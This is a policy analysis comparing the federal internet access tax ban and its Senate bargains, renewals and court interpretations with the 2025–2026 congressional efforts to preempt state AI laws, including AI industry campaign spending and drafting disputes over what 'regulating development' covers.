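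In December 2015 the House approved the final version of a customs bill containing the permanent ban. The counties complained that negotiators had "air-dropped" the provision, because neither chamber had included it in the version it first passed. Under Senate rules a member can object to such an addition, and keeping it in the bill then takes 60 votes. Sales-tax supporters therefore needed 41 senators to strip out the ban and keep the rest of the bill, and NACo believed they planned to do this. Durbin had also threatened to block the whole bill, according to *Full, permanent Internet access tax ban approved* (2016) on the tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes.

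Two days before the vote on February 11, 2016, Durbin and his allies dropped their opposition in exchange for Mitch McConnell's promise that the Senate would take up the sales-tax bill that year. Accounts differ on how firm the promise was. Don't Mess With Taxes describes a pledge to "move legislation this year", while NACo says he promised only to consider it "at some point" in 2016. In either account, the promise did not cover the House, where the bill had died before.

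Durbin's side had some reason to settle. Stripping out the permanent ban would have required dozens of senators to cast what looked like a vote for internet taxes in an election year. The customs bill had wide support, and even a successful objection would only have left the temporary tax ban in place until that October, when the same argument would have started again. After two years without progress, Durbin's side may have preferred a promise to another extension.

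The temporary ban had given supporters of the Marketplace Fairness Act a new chance to bargain at every deadline. They gave up those chances in return for one promise, and Congress never passed the act. In 2018 the Supreme Court let states require out-of-state sellers to collect sales tax, as the states had wanted, and it would have done so whether or not Durbin had held out.

### The line-up over the 2025 AI moratorium

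Much of organized business supported the 2025 AI moratorium. OpenAI had put federal preemption on a policy wish list for the Trump administration, according to press coverage collected by the advocacy group Tech Oversight (2025). Richards, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, argued that differing state laws hurt small businesses most because of legal fees. CCIA and Americans for Tax Reform also backed the moratorium, and TechNet, another technology trade association, thought a pause would give Congress time to write federal rules. The moratorium was also part of President Trump's budget package, so Republicans who opposed it had to defy their own leaders.

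State and federal officials from both parties opposed the proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation. On June 3, 2025, 260 state lawmakers from both parties wrote to Congress in "strong opposition", according to the law blog Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025). The law firm Goodwin (2025) noted criticism from both Republican and Democratic governors. On June 18, Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, held a briefing with the Republican attorney general of Tennessee and the Democratic attorney general of Washington. Cantwell pointed out there that even Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, wanted the provision removed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Senators Oppose 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulation* (2025).

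*AI Regulation's State-by-State Chaos Shows the Need for Federal Leadership* (Longe and Barkley, 2025), which supports the AI ban, counts 260 state legislators, 40 attorneys general and more than 100 organizations among its opponents and concludes that they were "protecting turf". This is partly right, since legislators and attorneys general would have lost power, as governors did under the tax ban. But it doesn't explain why consumer groups, unions, civil rights groups and religious organizations, which had no such power to lose, also opposed the AI ban (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*).

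States had AI laws they wanted to keep. Public Citizen estimated that the proposed AI moratorium would have blocked at least 200 state laws, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). They ranged from bans on deepfakes (realistic AI-generated images or recordings of people) to rules for self-driving cars. In 1998, only about a dozen states taxed internet access, and Congress let them continue.

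### How the Blackburn-Cruz deal collapsed

News From The States reported that on Friday, June 27, 2025, the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, allowed the narrower moratorium tied to the broadband money to stay in the budget bill. Blackburn was planning an amendment to remove it. Ted Cruz wanted her vote, and by Sunday they had agreed on the five-year version, with its exceptions for children and artists.

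Blackburn dropped her amendment. In a statement that Axios (2025) printed, she said she was "pleased" with the exemptions and looked forward to working with Cruz "in the coming months" on a privacy law and the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require online platforms to protect children from certain harms. Like Durbin nine years earlier, she gave up her opposition to preemption, expecting her own legislation to follow.

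The deal lasted about a day. Its weak point was the "undue or disproportionate burden" condition on the exemptions. The Consumer Federation of America's *New AI Moratorium Deal Makes Provision More Dangerous for Consumers* (2025) argued that the senators had made the provision worse. A statement in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, a collection of objections, added that state laws about new problems created by AI burden AI systems by design and so could not qualify for the exemptions. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety and the American Civil Liberties Union also opposed the new text. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, expected it to produce a great many lawsuits, according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association.

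Some supporters of preemption thought the compromise deserved a chance, including the R Street Institute, which published *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*. But Cruz needed people to trust the exceptions meant to protect them, and the groups that spoke for those people did not.

Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had meanwhile filed an amendment to strip the moratorium. If every Democrat supported it, they needed four Republicans. On Monday evening Blackburn withdrew from the deal, and Axios (2025) reported that she now supported removing the moratorium. She said the text was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" and that until Congress passed the children's safety bill and a privacy law, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens". By the end of the day she was leading the effort to remove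 the moratorium, with Cantwell and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican.

EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) reports that the Senate voted to strike the moratorium at about 4:30 on Tuesday morning. Hendrix cites a Politico report that a frustrated Cruz blamed "outside interests" for the collapse while urging senators to remove his own provision. Once he had given up, Republicans who favored the moratorium had little reason to go on record for it, so a provision that might have survived a close vote lost 99 to 1. A week later, *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* (2025), from Senator Blackburn's office, called the result a win for children, creators and conservatives.

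Blackburn never opposed preemption in principle, but she wanted Congress to pass the federal protections first. Her condition was stricter than Durbin's, because he accepted a promise instead.

### A new offer from the White House

The White House returned to her condition a year later. Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* that the White House was negotiating a trade with Congress in June 2026. Congress would block state AI laws and pass the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal age-verification requirement and the NO FAKES Act, which would protect people's voices and likenesses from AI copies. Free speech groups objected.

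This offer went to the children's advocates and artists who had helped defeat the 2025 deal. It contained much less for state governments. In the tax fight, retailers and states both wanted states to be able to collect sales tax online, so a deal that satisfied one would have satisfied the other. Under the AI offer, artists could get federal protection while their states lost their AI laws, and they might then have no further reason to help state attorneys general.

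Others remained opposed. In a November 2025 letter released by Representative Matsui's office (2025), House members objected to putting a moratorium in the defense bill. State legislators made a similar protest in 2026, according to *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*, from Senator Mike Moore's office. Groups representing industry, civil society and labor all opposed the June 2026 House draft, which paired preemption with federal safety rules, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Roll Call quoted a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

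The trade associations have also had a poor year in the states. CCIA opposed a broad AI bill in Connecticut and asked Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, to veto it in May 2026, but he signed it. The group's economist, Trevor Wagener, estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI, based on CCIA's own assumptions. Without that revenue, the estimate falls to about $39 billion in savings.

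### AI money in the 2026 midterms

The AI industry's campaign money went to both sides. The larger network, Leading the Future, is a group of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million and supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. In April 2026 the network announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

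Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has major backing from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. Janssen (2026), in *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*, traces the related nonprofit, Public First Action, to two former members of Congress, Republican Chris Stewart and Brad Carson, the Democrat who attacked the June draft as a ceiling. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million and, according to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, stipulated that it could not spend the money on elections. That condition may matter less than it sounds, since money for a group's other work can free up funds for campaigns. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, personally gave $1 million to the Public First network.

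The two sides' spending was fairly even early on. By June 2026, groups favoring lighter regulation had spent $22 million and safety groups nearly $28 million, according to Fortune (2026). *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an unsigned tracker of election filings, shows that Meta had its own committees, two of which were dormant and held a combined $65 million.

Sledge found that the networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, was running for Congress. Leading the Future attacked him and Public First supported him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so neither side gained much. Legislators mainly learned from Leading the Future's spending that AI safety is worth campaigning on.

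Leading the Future then avoided most close races. By late October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge's analysis. The largest exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, where Leading the Future's committees spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats for the whole cycle. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank. In October, OpenAI's Sam Altman had said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

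*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concludes that members of Congress will now fear the industry's committees less. That may be right, but the results are weaker evidence than they look, because it was a Democratic landslide and Stan reports that most Republicans whom either side backed in the closest races lost. Donors also have quieter ways to keep their access, such as direct contributions. Citation Needed's tracker lists $108,887 from AI companies and executives to Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, and $104,300 to Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader. Those sums are tiny beside $79 million, but they went to the two people who decide which bills the House considers.

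### What voters think

Advocacy groups that opposed the 2025 moratorium commissioned polls and announced majorities on their side. The results of such polls depend a lot on wording. A question about protecting children from chatbots will get a different answer from one about making a small business follow fifty sets of rules, and preempting state AI laws involves both issues.

Voters' feelings about AI in general are clearer. In November 2026 they rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. WYSU (2026) had already described growing discomfort over jobs, energy bills and the effect on society. In *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta*, Tom Perriello (2026), a former Democratic congressman campaigning that autumn, compared the override to the 1990s trade agreement that many workers blame for lost factory jobs. He relied on what he heard on the campaign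 trail, which is good evidence of what angry voters tell a candidate but poor evidence of how many there are. The hostility crosses party lines, at least among activists. Janssen (2026), in *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, finds the socialist senator and Trump's former strategist on the same side.

None of this shows how voters feel about preemption. People can oppose a data center because of its local power and water use without having any view on whether California or Congress should regulate AI models. Hashim, who expects tougher federal law, doubts that AI decided many votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Still, the public mood affects what politicians fear. A member of Congress who opposed the tax ban risked an ad about taxing the internet, while one who supports the AI override risks an ad about protecting AI companies.

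### What the tax ban's authors have said

Neither Cox nor Wyden appears to have said publicly whether the tax ban is a good model for AI. In 1996 they also wrote Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what their users post, and in 2023 both said that it should not protect a company from liability for what its chatbot writes. This suggests they don't assume that a rule they wrote for the 1990s internet should carry over to AI.

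Wyden must have voted to strip the 2025 AI moratorium, since only Thom Tillis voted to keep it. In October 2026, Wyden proposed a new federal excise tax on data centers and an end to some of their tax breaks, according to NOTUS's *Democrats’ Split on AI Grows as a New Plan Emerges*. He said communities were "rightfully questioning" whether the rapid building of data centers would benefit them. The proposed tax was one of roughly half a dozen competing Democratic approaches to public unease over AI, including a moratorium on building data centers.

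It is a little awkward that Wyden, who protected the internet from special taxes, has proposed a special tax on AI data centers. But the 1998 Act binds only states and localities, and it protects only the customer's connection, not the provider's property. Wyden could fairly say that he never promised technology companies a general tax exemption.

His views will soon carry more weight because the Democratic victory puts him in line to chair the Senate Finance Committee, as OPB's *Democrats will try to roll back Medicaid cuts, stop tariffs* (2026) reported. That committee controls tax law, but the override has gone through the Commerce Committee, where Cantwell was the senior Democrat in 2025. If she becomes its chair, the committee that promoted the 2025 moratorium will have a leader who helped defeat it.

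### How the two line-ups differ

The internet tax ban had no visible victims because states lost only revenue they had never collected. The 2025 AI moratorium threatened laws that protected particular people, including Tennessee's musicians and children. An override of state laws with no federal replacement is therefore much harder to pass, and the collapse of the Blackburn-Cruz compromise is good evidence of that.

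An override could be easier to renew than to pass. To pass, it will probably have to exempt laws on children and artists convincingly, as the FRONTIER Act already does for minors. The laws it still blocks would then tend to protect people who can't easily tell they have been harmed. For example, a job applicant rejected by a biased program usually gets the same email as other rejected applicants. If the children's groups and the artists have what they want by the time the override expires, its remaining opponents could be nearly as easy to ignore as the state tax departments were.

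Party mattered little in the tax fight, where the main division was between Congress and the states. In 2025 Democrats were nearly united against the AI moratorium, while Republican national leaders were at odds with many of the party's state officials. Democrats have since begun to disagree about how much state law to give up for federal safety rules. Hashim estimates that with 56 Senate seats they would need only four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. He expects a tougher bill than the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption, in early 2027. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, emphasizes Trump's veto and hopes it will force a compromise on light regulation.

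Both forecasts depend on the president, since overriding his veto would take at least eleven Senate Republicans. That makes preempting state AI laws harder than passing the tax ban, but a law that both parties had negotiated and taken credit for would be easier to renew without much debate.

Industry was much more united in the tax fight than it is over AI. Retailers and online sellers fought over sales tax, but no company gained by making its own customers' internet access more expensive. A bill that only blocked state AI rules would face opponents who also have AI industry money. I expect the split to narrow if the bill included federal safety rules, because the same law could give Public First the safeguards it wants and Leading the Future the single set of rules it wants. After complying for a few years, companies on both sides might ask Congress to keep the law.

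State officials look more united against the AI override than they were against the tax ban. Thirteen states could accept the tax ban at first because their own taxes were safe. Officials are also harder to win over with concessions this time. In the tax fight, Congress could always offer states the power to collect online sales tax, but the attorneys general and legislators who oppose the AI override mostly want to keep the power they have. That helps them prevent an override with nothing attached, but it could leave them isolated if Congress settles with their allies.

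A children's group that accepts preemption in return for a later vote on its own bill would risk what happened to Durbin and other sales-tax supporters, who accepted a similar promise in 2016. Putting both measures in the same law would remove the need for a promise. If the preemption expires, the group should want its own protections to last longer, or it will have to bargain for them again when the preemption comes up for renewal.

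## How Congress and the courts decided what the ban covered

In 1998 most people connected to the internet over dial-up, and the tax ban's wording suited that technology. Congress rewrote the definition of "internet access" in 2004 and again in 2007 as the technology changed. It left the courts to decide which taxes on online sales are discriminatory. A federal override of state AI laws would invite similar disputes, and AI is harder to define than an internet connection.

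### From dial-up to DSL

The original definition covered a service that let users reach content, email and other services over the internet, and it excluded "telecommunications services". That division was easy to apply to dial-up. Most states could not tax what a household paid a company such as America Online for access, but any state could tax what it paid the phone company for the line.

DSL blurred that division because it carried high-speed internet traffic over the phone company's wires, and many states therefore taxed it as a phone service. In a state with a 6% tax, a household paying $45 a month for DSL could owe $2.70, while a neighbor with a comparable cable connection owed nothing.

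In December 2004 Congress narrowed the exclusion. Telecommunications services now counted as internet access if they were "purchased, used, or sold by a provider of Internet access" to provide that access. This ended the taxes on DSL after the grace period. The law still let states tax phone calls made over the internet, because otherwise customers could have avoided phone taxes by moving their calls online.

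### The capacity that providers rent

An internet provider has to buy services to offer its own, such as the lease of a high-capacity fiber line that carries its customers' traffic to the main internet networks. Suppose the lease costs $10,000 a month and serves 500 households. A 6% tax on the lease comes to $600 a month, or $1.20 per household, which the provider will probably add to its prices. It was unclear whether the 2004 wording banned that tax.

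White and his colleagues at the Government Accountability Office concluded in January 2006 that the ban did not cover "acquired services", their term for what internet providers buy in order to deliver access. The law defined internet access as a service that enables users to get online, so they read the ban as protecting the provider's sale to its customer. In their view, the wording added in 2004 only settled whether a telecommunications service could be part of that protected sale, and did not extend the ban to the provider's own separate purchases. They gave little weight to what legislators had said about "wholesale" services, because many of those remarks concerned earlier drafts.

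Telecommunications companies disagreed, as did two of the law's sponsors, Ron Wyden and George Allen, who responded the same day in a press release, *Wyden, Allen Blast GAO Report on Internet Taxes* (2006). Wyden complained that the office had not consulted the legislators who wrote the law. Allen said Congress had clearly intended to "ban Internet access taxes at both the retail and wholesale level", and that the Congressional Budget Office and the governors' own association had read the law that way.

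The word "purchased" was the sponsors' best evidence. If the ban protected only sales to customers, it is odd that Congress mentioned purchases by providers. White answered that a provider might purchase a service to resell it as part of its package. That reading is possible but slightly strained.

Kansas and Ohio were among the states that gave up these taxes before the dispute was settled, and officials in Mississippi and Rhode Island said their states would do the same. The federal government's auditor thought all four could keep the taxes.

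Congress settled the question in October 2007 by adding "the purchase, use or sale of telecommunications by a provider" to the definition. It also replaced "telecommunications services" with the broader "telecommunications". That change removed White's argument that the 2004 wording did not cover DSL and cable connections because communications law no longer classed them as telecommunications "services".

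In the 2007 law, Congress told courts to draw no conclusion about whether the earlier ban had covered the taxes still in dispute. It let states keep collecting those taxes until June 30, 2008, if they were already enforcing them and had either issued a public ruling or gone to court before July 2007. States that had insisted on their reading of the ban got eight more months of revenue, while those that had stopped collecting out of caution seem to have got nothing.

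The same rewrite protected email, instant messaging, home pages and personal online storage even when a customer buys them separately from a connection. The Louisiana Board of Tax Appeals held in 2023 that Apple's iCloud storage counts as internet access on this basis, although it does not connect anyone to the internet.

Both changes to the definition came in laws that renewed the ban. Renewals gave companies a chance to ask for wider protection as well as more time, and twice they got it. States won some limits in the same laws, such as the right to tax internet telephone calls. Renewals of an AI override would therefore probably change its scope as well as its end date, and drafters could adjust the definition of "artificial intelligence" in many ways.

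### A ban with no agency to explain it

Unlike many federal laws, the 1998 Act has no federal agency that may issue guidance on it, according to the Multistate Tax Commission, so binding answers come only from lawsuits. A ruling by one state's courts usually binds only that state, and sometimes it depends heavily on the facts of one company's product.

State tax departments fill some of the gap with letters to taxpayers. Colorado decided in 2015 that services for sending bulk email were internet access because they resembled ordinary email. South Carolina decided in 2017 that access to an online database was not internet access. Each ruling is sensible enough, but a company selling in every state has to follow all of them. The Act was supposed to spare online businesses a patchwork of state taxes, but it left them with a smaller set of differences in how states interpret it.

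Most of the lawsuits end up in state courts because the Tax Injunction Act of 1937 generally stops federal trial courts from blocking a state tax if the state's own courts offer an adequate remedy. The commission's list of cases, drafted in July 2026, includes no US Supreme Court decisions and two by federal trial courts, both in suits that local governments brought against online travel companies.

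The Congressional Research Service concludes that courts have read the Act's restrictions narrowly. One reason is probably a line of Supreme Court decisions that treat taxation as central to a state's existence and presume that Congress did not mean to interfere with it. States defending AI laws could not rely on those decisions, so courts may not read a ban on state AI rules as narrowly.

### How to tell whether a tax is discriminatory

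The commission's draft turns the definition of a discriminatory tax into a series of questions, which come down to these:

1. Is the charge a tax? A duty to collect sales tax from customers counts as one.
2. Does it apply to sales made over the internet?
3. Is there a similar product or service that people buy some other way?
4. Does the state treat the offline version better, by not taxing it, taxing it at a lower rate or making someone else collect the tax?

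If the answer to all four questions is yes, the tax is at risk, and the commission advises checking the last two again. The state's motives are irrelevant and the Act has no exception for small differences, so even an accidental, trivial difference could in principle invalidate a tax.

The third question is the hardest to answer because the Act does not define "similar". The commission gives the example of a vinyl record and a music streaming service. Both provide music, but a subscriber can search millions of songs, while a record holds about a dozen. Whether a court calls them similar depends on whether it thinks mainly about the music or about what the customer can do.

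### One tax that fell and two that stood

In *Performance Marketing Association v. Hamer* (2013), the Illinois Supreme Court struck down a law that made out-of-state online retailers collect the state's use tax if they paid people in Illinois for sales made through links they posted. If a blogger in Chicago linked to an Oregon shoe shop and earned $5 for every pair her readers bought, the shop had to collect Illinois tax.

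Three of the four questions were easy. A duty to collect a tax counts as a tax, the sales were online, and the state admitted that the law did not cover similar arrangements in print or broadcasting. On the fourth, Illinois argued that a link was different from an advertisement because it resembled a salesperson seeking orders. The court disagreed, since the blogger never deals with the buyer. It compared the link to a promotional code in a newspaper or radio advertisement, which also lets a shop see which sales the advertisement produced. The court struck down the law because it taxed the arrangement online but not offline.

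In *Labell v. City of Chicago* (2019), an Illinois appeals court upheld the city's extension of its 9% amusement tax to streaming. The tax adds $1.35 to a $15 subscription. Subscribers pointed out that Chicago treated jukeboxes, pinball machines and small live performances differently. The court replied that people mostly stream at home on their own devices, while jukeboxes and pinball machines belong to businesses and sit in public places. It found no similar offline product and decided the case on the third question.

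The court's reasoning is open to criticism. It distinguished the Illinois Supreme Court's decision partly because the services in *Labell* were not "identical", but the Act requires only that they be similar. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the opinion contains no such comparison between streaming and small live performances. A subscriber who watches a filmed concert at home might reasonably see some similarity between the two.

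In *Gartner v. Department of Revenue* (2020), the research company Gartner sold online access to its library of reports. Washington state classed this as a "digital automated service" and taxed it at a higher combined rate than professional services that depend on human effort. Gartner said it was selling the same research that it sent to other clients by email or on CD, which the state taxed at the lower rate. The appeals court held that a searchable library run by software is a different service from a report sent by email.

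Gartner's comparison was also weak because an emailed report travels over the internet too, and the Act allows a state to tax two online products differently. Only the comparison with a CD could have helped the company, and few customers would regard a CD as a substitute for a whole library.

Illinois lost in 2013 because its law treated the same kind of advertising differently online and offline. Chicago and Washington won because judges found that the products being compared also differed in where people used them or how they worked. Arizona won in a similar way in 2023. ADP, a payroll company, objected that the state taxed its automated software but not payroll work done by hand, and the court said the distinction depended on ADP's business model, not on the internet. A careful drafter can usually find such a distinction, so the ban on discriminatory taxes restrains states less than its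 wording suggests, while the ban on access taxes leaves them little room.

### Recent cases

The newer decisions disagree on what "similar" means. In 2024 the Louisiana Board of Tax Appeals found that Apple Music resembled satellite radio, which a separate federal law exempts from state tax. The board held that the 1998 Act's rule still applied even though Congress had created the exemption. A federal tax exemption can therefore extend to a competing online product. A year later a California court rejected Disney's claim that streaming resembled renting a DVD, although both can deliver the same film.

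In 2026 a Missouri appeals court made it easier for companies that sell internet access and telephone service at one price to show how much of a bill was for internet access. It ruled that AT&T's wireless business could rely on past patterns of use instead of exact figures.

The largest test is Maryland's tax on digital advertising, enacted in 2021 over the governor's veto. The tax is 2.5% to 10% of a company's revenue from digital advertisements in the state, and the rate rises with its worldwide revenue. Companies with less than $100 million in worldwide revenue are exempt. Maryland has no such tax on newspaper or billboard advertising, so the case again depends on whether online and offline advertising are similar. The 2013 Illinois decision helps the companies because it treated an online link as ordinary advertising. Maryland can answer that an advertisement chosen using a person's browsing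 history is a different product from a billboard that everyone on the highway sees.

A county judge ruled against Maryland's tax in 2022, partly because of the 1998 Act. The state's highest court threw out that ruling the next year because the companies challenging the tax had not first gone through the state's tax appeals process. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that the Tax Injunction Act blocked the federal challenge to the tax itself. Three years after Maryland enacted the tax, the courts had still not settled whether federal law allowed it.

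### Whether Congress can simply forbid states to act

A separate objection is that the 1998 Act may be unconstitutional. Under the Tenth Amendment's anti-commandeering doctrine, Congress may regulate people and companies but not order state governments to regulate them. In *Murphy v. NCAA*, the 2018 sports-betting case, the Supreme Court applied the same rule to a ban on state legislation, because it saw no meaningful difference between ordering a legislature to pass a law and forbidding it to pass one.

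Some scholars read *Murphy* as a threat to any statute that tells states what they may not enact. The 1998 Act begins "No State or political subdivision thereof may impose", which is an order to governments, and it contains no federal internet tax for state law to conflict with. On this reading, Congress could choose whether to tax internet access itself but could not forbid states from taxing it.

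Other scholars emphasize what private parties gain. The betting provision only stopped the state from lifting its own prohibition, and gave nobody a federal right to take bets. The 1998 Act does give internet providers and their customers a right to be free of certain taxes, and companies have gone to court to claim it. On this view, the Act is ordinary preemption even though its first line mentions states. The Court in *Murphy* described the Airline Deregulation Act, which has a similar form, as valid.

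The second reading is more persuasive because the first would put the airline law in doubt, which the Court took care to protect. But the Congressional Research Service found few cases on the question, partly because Congress rarely preempts state taxes.

The 2025 AI moratorium would have depended on the same argument, since it set no federal rule for AI companies. A court could have held that the moratorium gave them a right to build and sell AI products free of state AI rules. Arnold and Bullock warned that letting companies enforce the Senate version in court would violate the Byrd Rule, but that private right is also the ban's best defense under *Murphy*. The fix they suggested, making lost grant money the only penalty, would have avoided both the Byrd Rule problem and the *Murphy* problem.

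The June 2026 draft and the FRONTIER Act have a stronger legal basis because they put federal duties on AI companies and displace state duties on the same subjects. They would need the private-right argument mainly where they block a state rule without replacing it. These points do not answer Goodman's other objection, that some AI use is too local for Congress to regulate as interstate commerce.

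### "Regulating", "targeting" and "development"

A tax is fairly easy to identify because somebody has to pay it, but regulation is harder to identify. The Senate's 2025 text covered any state law "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, and its exceptions depended partly on whether a law was general. The Institute for Law & AI notes that little is certain about which laws such exemptions protect. The safest definition of a general law is one that does not single out AI. But if a state added the words "including by means of artificial intelligence" to its fraud statute, the statute would mention AI and still apply to everyone, and a court could reasonably rule either way on whether it was general.

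The June 2026 draft uses narrower wording, preempting state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The sponsors' section-by-section summary, which Representative Jay Obernolte's office published, describes the clause as covering laws "specifically targeting" development. The two verbs could lead to different results, because targeting requires intent and a law can regulate development unintentionally.

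Bullock thinks courts would apply the draft's phrase, "specifically regulating", by looking mainly at a state law's effects. He places its breadth between that of two other phrases Congress has used. "Relating to" is much broader and can catch a law that merely refers to the subject. "Expressly regulates", from the federal law on commercial email, is narrower because a court need only read what the state law says. No existing preemption statute uses the draft's phrase, so there is no direct precedent. But in *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which federal law stopped states from regulating. Bullock expects judges to treat AI laws the same way, so that a state could not regulate training by calling its law a rule about sales.

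On that basis he calls the draft's preemption sweeping. Out of Control's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* replies that the same clause is extremely narrow, and raises the concern that the two sides in Congress do not agree on what deal is on offer. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says only that the clause could preempt several state laws on developers. Because specialists disagree this much over one clause, litigation is very likely.

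### A chatbot law under the June draft

Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act is one of the laws that Bullock thinks the draft might or might not preempt. Like other state laws, it regulates chatbot operators to protect children. Complying with it might mean keeping a chatbot from encouraging a child to hurt himself.

Idaho's law singles out conversational AI, so the draft's exemption for general laws doesn't cover it. The draft also exempts laws on what happens after a model's release, including how companies offer AI products to the public. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a chatbot law that deals with how companies offer the product would be easier to preserve under that exemption. Based on its wording, Idaho's law probably survives.

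The draft defines development to include training and adjusting the model before release. If the company can comply by adding a filter that blocks dangerous messages, the law affects only the released product. But if filters miss too many messages and the company must retrain the model to comply, Idaho is in effect telling it how to train the model. A court that looks at the law's effects would then strike it down, while one that looks at its wording would uphold it.

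The court would then have to decide a technical question as well as a legal one, and the answer could change over time. A law that was invalid when filters were poor might become valid when they improved. The answer could also differ between companies, because a business that rents someone else's model may be able to add only a filter, while the company that built the model can retrain it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) argues that the division between development and deployment doesn't work because all the core safety work takes place during development. That is an overstatement, since filters and age checks at deployment matter too, but the basic point is sound. The 1998 Act had a similar problem with DSL, which was both a phone service and an internet connection, and Congress had to amend the definition.

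The FRONTIER Act would avoid most of this dispute because its exemption for laws protecting minors would very probably cover Idaho's law. Courts would still have to decide what "new" obligations means.

AI companies could get rulings sooner than the companies fighting Maryland's tax. The Tax Injunction Act covers only taxes, so a developer could go straight to federal court, and an appeals court's ruling would apply in several states. But the acquired-services dispute lasted from the 2004 amendment until Congress rewrote the definition almost three years later, about as long as the June draft's ban. A three-year override could expire before the courts settle what it covers. Meanwhile, cautious officials might stop enforcing laws the override doesn't affect, as Kansas and Ohio stopped collecting a tax they may have been entitled to.

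The sponsors' opinions would not settle what the bill covers, just as Wyden's did not settle what the tax ban covered in 2006. But they could write their list of displaced state laws into the bill. Congress did something similar in 2007, when it protected certain state business taxes by specifying the years in which states had enacted them. Bullock believes that if the draft clearly preempted only the safety laws for the most advanced models, most of the AI safety groups now opposing it would support it or stay neutral. But a closed list would leave states free to pass new laws on AI development, and those are the laws that the companies asking for an override most want to prevent.

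## What states did while the ban was in force

The tax ban stopped most states from taxing internet bills, but it left them free to tax much of what people bought online and to regulate the internet, and they did a lot of both. A broad federal override of state AI rules would take away states' power to regulate AI, and it is much less clear what they could use instead.

### What the states gave up

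The Congressional Budget Office's *S. 150 Internet Tax Nondiscrimination Act* (2003) gave the early estimate of $80 million to $120 million a year for the grandfathered taxes, counting only what as many as ten states were already collecting. In November the Congressional Budget Office (2003) told Senator Lamar Alexander that states and localities were also collecting at least $40 million a year from DSL lines, an amount that would probably pass $80 million by 2008. Together the two estimates put the loss at $160 million to $200 million a year by 2008, or slightly more.

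These sums were small for state budgets. The older taxes alone came to about 0.1% of tax revenue. White and his colleagues at the Government Accountability Office found that Texas collected about $50 million in 2004, or about 0.17% of its tax revenue. State tax officials told them the amounts were not significant, though one called the loss another step in the erosion of the tax base.

States worried much more about their taxes on telephone service, which brought in more than $20 billion a year, about a hundred times as much as taxes on internet access. If phone calls moved online and counted as internet access, states could lose much of that money. Internet News' *States Cry Foul Over Internet Access Tax Ban* reported that the Multistate Tax Commission said the 2003 House bill could cost states and localities up to $9 billion by 2006, and that a House committee aide denied this. Congress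 removed most of the threat to phone taxes in 2004 by letting states tax internet calls.

Revenue from the access taxes grew sharply. According to Boesen's Tax Foundation article, *States Should Be Allowed to Levy Sales Taxes on Internet Access*, the taxes brought in $563 million a year for seven states by 2014 and would have brought in nearly $1 billion for the last six in fiscal year 2021. The 2021 figure is at least eight times what the budget office thought ten states were collecting in 2003. The estimates used different methods, but most of the growth is probably real, because far more people had bought broadband and mobile data plans. Each customer still paid little. When the last taxes ended in 2020, many South Dakotans saved only a few dollars on their monthly bills, according to SDPB, the state's public broadcaster.

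### The taxes nobody imposed

None of these figures covers the states that never had an access tax. In *Congress Should End*, published by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities in July 2014, Michael Mazerov estimated what those states might have raised. He divided internet providers' 2012 revenue by the number of broadband connections to get an average price of $40.03 a month. He left out 15% of connections to allow for tax-exempt customers and people who would cancel or buy less, and applied the sales tax rates of 38 states and the District of Columbia. The result was almost $6.5 billion a year, or about $3 a month for each connection.

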